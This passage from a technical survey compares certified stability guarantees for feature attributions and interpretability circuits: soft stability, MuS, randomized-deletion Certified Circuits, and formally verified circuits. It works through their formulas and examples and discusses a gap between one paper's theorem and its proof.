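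Certify wasn't unusually stable on average either. On the recurrent network, it scored 0.692 on short film reviews and 0.811 on Yelp, nearly identical to the scores for gradient times input. The plain gradient-length method scored 0.860 and 0.887. Yin and colleagues left Certify out of their BERT experiments because the bounding techniques of the time didn't work on deep transformers.

### Soft stability

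Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, certify something closer to the explanation. In their opening example, a network labels a photograph "loggerhead sea turtle". LIME picks out some patches of the image, and the network gives the same label from those patches alone. But adding three more patches changes the label to "coral reef".

Here the model, the photograph and the explanation stay fixed, and only the number of extra patches varies. An explanation is *hard stable* at radius r if adding up to r patches never changes the prediction. This resembles the sufficient reasons for the refused loan, except that the hidden patches can only take their actual values. *Soft stability* is the probability that the prediction stays the same when we add a set of patches chosen at random from all sets of up to r.

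We can estimate that probability by trying N random additions and counting how often the prediction survives. To be within ε of the true probability, with a chance of at most δ of being wrong, we need

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Jin and colleagues set both ε and δ to 0.1, which gives 2.996/0.02, or 150 samples. If the prediction is unchanged by 120 of the 150 additions, the estimate is 80%, and we can be at least 90% confident that the true figure is between 70% and 90%. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take 14,979 samples. The number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the image or the model, so the method works on models far too large for exact proofs.

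The random choice mostly selects the largest additions allowed. In the image experiments by Jin and colleagues, an explanation contains 49 of 196 patches, which leaves 147 hidden. There are 529,544 ways to add up to three of these, and 98% of them add exactly three. An explanation could therefore have a very high soft stability at radius 3 even if adding one particular patch by itself changed the prediction. They mention a stricter version that calculates the rate separately for each number of added patches and takes the lowest.

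They also use sampling to certify what they call hard stability, which allows no exceptions. If 22 random additions all leave the prediction unchanged, we can be 90% confident that at most 10% of additions would change it. But 10% of 529,544 additions is nearly 53,000, so passing this test does not establish hard stability.

An earlier method, MuS, does exclude every exception, but only for a smoothed model that averages its predictions over randomly masked inputs. If each feature survives the masking with probability λ, the certified radius is

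r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2λ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the smoothed model's probabilities for its two most likely labels. With λ = 0.25 and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, r is 1.4, so the guarantee covers one added feature. Even complete certainty would give only two. A smaller λ gives a larger radius but makes the model less accurate. The guarantee also doesn't carry over to the original model, which is usually the one we want to explain.

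On images, LIME and SHAP had higher soft stability than two gradient-based methods, and all four did better than random patches. On the language model RoBERTa, the methods were harder to tell apart. These comparisons show how reliably a prediction stays the same once we have an explanation, but not whether LIME would choose the same patches again, because the test never reruns LIME. Soft stability is therefore closer to the sufficiency score than to stability as Yin and colleagues define it.

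### Voting on a circuit

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do rerun the explanation method. They want to know whether a circuit would change if the analyst had used slightly different examples, which is a common source of disagreement between circuits. Their procedure works with any method of circuit discovery:

1. Collect examples of the behaviour, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles.
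2. Delete each example at random with probability p_del.
3. Run circuit discovery on the examples that remain.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, and count how often each component appears in the circuit.
5. Certify a component as "in" if its share of the votes is above a threshold τ, and as "out" if the share of votes against it is above τ. Otherwise abstain, and leave the component out of the final circuit.

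To be certified, a component must clear the threshold by a margin too large to attribute to luck. A correction for testing thousands of components at once keeps the chance of certifying any of them by mistake at 0.1%.

The certified radius is the number of examples that somebody could add, delete or replace:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.9, this is log 0.55 / log 0.9 = 5.67, so the radius is 5.

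The formula comes from *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023), which presents a defence against attackers who disguise malicious software by editing a few bytes. The detector classifies copies of a file with random bytes deleted, takes a vote, and abstains when the vote is too close. For 91% of test files, the classification was correct and certified to withstand any 128 edits. This took about a thousand runs per file, whereas checking all the possible edits would have taken more than 10³⁰⁸.

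Random deletions can also protect against insertions and replacements. Suppose two analysts have datasets that differ by five edits, and they make the same random choices about the examples they share. With probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, all the examples that differ are deleted, so both analysts have the same subset and find the same circuit. Their votes can therefore differ in at most 41% of runs. A component with over 95% of the first analyst's votes must have over 54% of the second's, which is still a majority. With six edits, the share could fall to 48%, so the certificate covers only up to five edits.

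The radius depends only on τ and p_del, so the analyst sets it before looking at any data. The data determine only how many components qualify.

### A gap between the theorem and its proof

Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays exactly the same for any dataset within the radius, but their proof shows only that the majority vote on each certified component stays the same. A component's share of the vote could fall from 95% to 54% and still be a majority, but the method would then abstain and drop the component from the circuit.

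A single edit to the dataset can change the circuit. The paper's image experiments use τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.6, which give a radius of 1. Suppose circuit discovery includes a neuron whenever the subset contains at least one of six particular photographs. All six are missing from 0.6⁶ ≈ 4.7% of subsets, so the neuron gets 95.3% of the votes and, with enough runs, qualifies. If somebody deletes one of the six photographs, the neuron's share falls to 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92.2%, and it no longer qualifies. Adding the photograph back would return the neuron to the circuit.

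The weaker guarantee is still useful because, if two analysts' datasets are within the radius of each other, one can't certify a component as "in" while the other certifies it as "out". But one may include a component on which the other abstains, so their final circuits can differ.

The circuits were very stable when only the random deletions changed. Across 40 runs with different seeds on each of 100 image classes, pairs of circuits for the same class had an average Jaccard index of 0.973.

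### What the certified circuits could do

The main experiments used the image classifier ResNet-101 and GPT-2 small. The table gives the best accuracy each kind of circuit reached at any size and the share of the model's components that circuit kept. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that researchers chose because classifiers mislabel them. The GPT-2 tasks are choosing the right name and a later year, as in earlier circuit studies.

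| Test | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 78% | 83% (kept 70%) | 95% (kept 34%) |
| ImageNet-A photographs | 7% | 60% (kept 40%) | 94% (kept 34%) |
| GPT-2: right name | 100% | 100% (kept 30%) | 100% (kept 13%) |
| GPT-2: later year | 100% | 100% (kept 4%) | 100% (kept 1%) |

The striking image results may partly reflect how the experiment measured accuracy. Each circuit is for one class and is tested only on pictures of that class. A crocodile circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100%, so removing components that support other labels could raise the score without making the circuit any better at recognising crocodiles. On a vision transformer, a newer kind of image model, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points.

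The GPT-2 accuracies don't have this problem, because the right answer varies between prompts. Here the gain is in size, and the certified radii are much larger, at 8 to 59 edits. But each task had only 100 prompts, and the largest radii required deleting each prompt with probability 0.99. A run then keeps one prompt on average, and 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of runs should keep none. A component can then win 85% of the votes only if it also wins votes from empty datasets or if those datasets are redrawn. Votes from empty datasets would reflect the method's default rather than the task, and redrawing would change the deletion probabilities that the proof assumes.

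In the image experiments, accuracy also deteriorated at the larger radii of 11 and 59 when there were only 50 photographs per class. With 1,000 photographs, circuits certified for 59 edits still did better than ordinary ones. Certification added little computing time, because the software could score each photograph once and reuse the scores. Certifying a circuit took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1 second for finding an ordinary one.

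### Proving that a circuit matches the model

A circuit can be stable under changes to the dataset and still give different outputs from the model. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, address this by taking a fixed circuit and proving that it matches the model throughout a region of inputs. In symbols, a circuit passes if

|c(z) − m(z)| ≤ t for every z within ε of the chosen images,

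where c(z) and m(z) are the circuit's and the model's raw scores for the correct label, and t is a tolerance.

To check this, they join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input. They then use a verifier, a program that calculates bounds on a network's outputs, to determine whether any permitted input can push the two scores more than t apart. To find a circuit, they start with the whole model and try removing one component at a time. They leave a component out only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still matches the model.

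All the resulting circuits pass by construction. Ordinary circuits, which the same removal procedure produces with a check on three images instead of a proof, often fail. The guarantee adds little to a circuit's size.

| Task | Components in the model | Ordinary circuits that pass | Average size, ordinary | Average size, verified | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 72 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
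| Handwritten digits | 31 | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

An ordinary circuit took less than half a second to find. The verified circuits also grow quickly as the region gets larger. For handwritten digits, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average size from 15.8 to 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons, so the larger circuit is guaranteed to match the model mainly because it includes nearly all of it.

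Hadad and colleagues apply the same technique to the choice of what replaces a removed signal, which had caused so much disagreement between circuits. They require a circuit to match the full model for any values the removed neurons could take on nearby images. On the digits, only 58% of circuits found with zero ablation and 56% of those found with mean ablation met this requirement.

Of these guarantees, this one is the closest to causal faithfulness, because it compares the circuit with the model under a family of interventions. More than one circuit can still satisfy it. In a toy example from the paper, a network combines six parts with XOR, so its output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. One part carries the input x₂, two carry x₁, two carry x₁ XOR x₂, and the last is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the output is always x₂. The part that carries x₂ matches the network on every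 input by itself. So does a circuit made of one x₁ part and one x₁ XOR x₂ part, which shares no parts with the first circuit.

Removal doesn't distinguish the two circuits either. If we set either circuit's parts to 0 in the full network, the output becomes 0 for every input. Each circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, and the behaviour disappears without it.

Model size is the main practical limit. These models have between 8 and 72 components, compared with the 32,491 edges in the usual graph of GPT-2 small. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to work on larger models as verifiers improve.

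### The guarantees compared

| Method | What may vary | What the guarantee covers | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify | Word embeddings, within a small distance | Upper and lower limits on the model's score | Whether the ranking of words changes |
| Soft stability | Which extra features the model gets, chosen at random | The chance that the prediction stays the same, within a margin of error | The worst addition, and whether the method would choose the same features again |
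| Certified Circuits | Up to r examples in the dataset | The majority vote on each certified component | Whether the component stays above the threshold, and whether the circuit matches the model |
| Verified circuits | Inputs near the chosen images, or the values of removed components | The gap between a fixed circuit's score and the model's | Larger changes, and other circuits that match equally well |

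None of these guarantees covers an analyst's choice of a different attribution method or measure of success. A certified explanation could still conflict with one that another competent analyst produced.

### Leaving out what is unstable

Anani and colleagues regard abstaining as an advantage because it removes *spurious* components, which respond to things that tend to appear alongside the object. For the class "digital watch", the certified neurons responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the neurons the method abstained on responded to hands and wrists.

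But if the model uses wrists to recognise watches, an explanation that omits them is less faithful. "Spurious" means that wrists are a poor reason to label something a watch, but models often rely on poor reasons. Someone checking the model for such reliance would want to know about the wrists.

The experiments suggest that the model does use at least some of the omitted components. On ImageNet-A, the full model classifies about 7% of the pictures correctly and the certified circuits about 94%, so they must disagree on at least 87%. The circuits therefore don't explain why the model gets these pictures wrong. Compared with a plain majority vote, leaving out components that had only a modest majority raised accuracy considerably, so those components, which Anani and colleagues call harmful, were affecting the output.

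Their approach makes more sense if the aim is to find the parts of a model that recognise watches in any setting. That is a different behaviour from the model's answers on a particular set of photographs, and a circuit could explain one well and the other poorly.

A split vote can also have more than one cause. A neuron may be so close to the cutoff for inclusion that small differences between subsets decide the vote, in which case leaving it out probably does little damage. Or the neuron may matter a great deal, but only for photographs that show a wrist, so its votes depend on how many of those each subset contains. The method already separates undecided components from rejected ones, so analysts could list the undecided ones separately. They could then repeat the vote on photographs with wrists and on those without. If the wrist neurons are clearly voted in for the first group and out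 for the second, the split reflected a real difference in how the model handles the two groups, and the neurons belong in the explanation for photographs with wrists.
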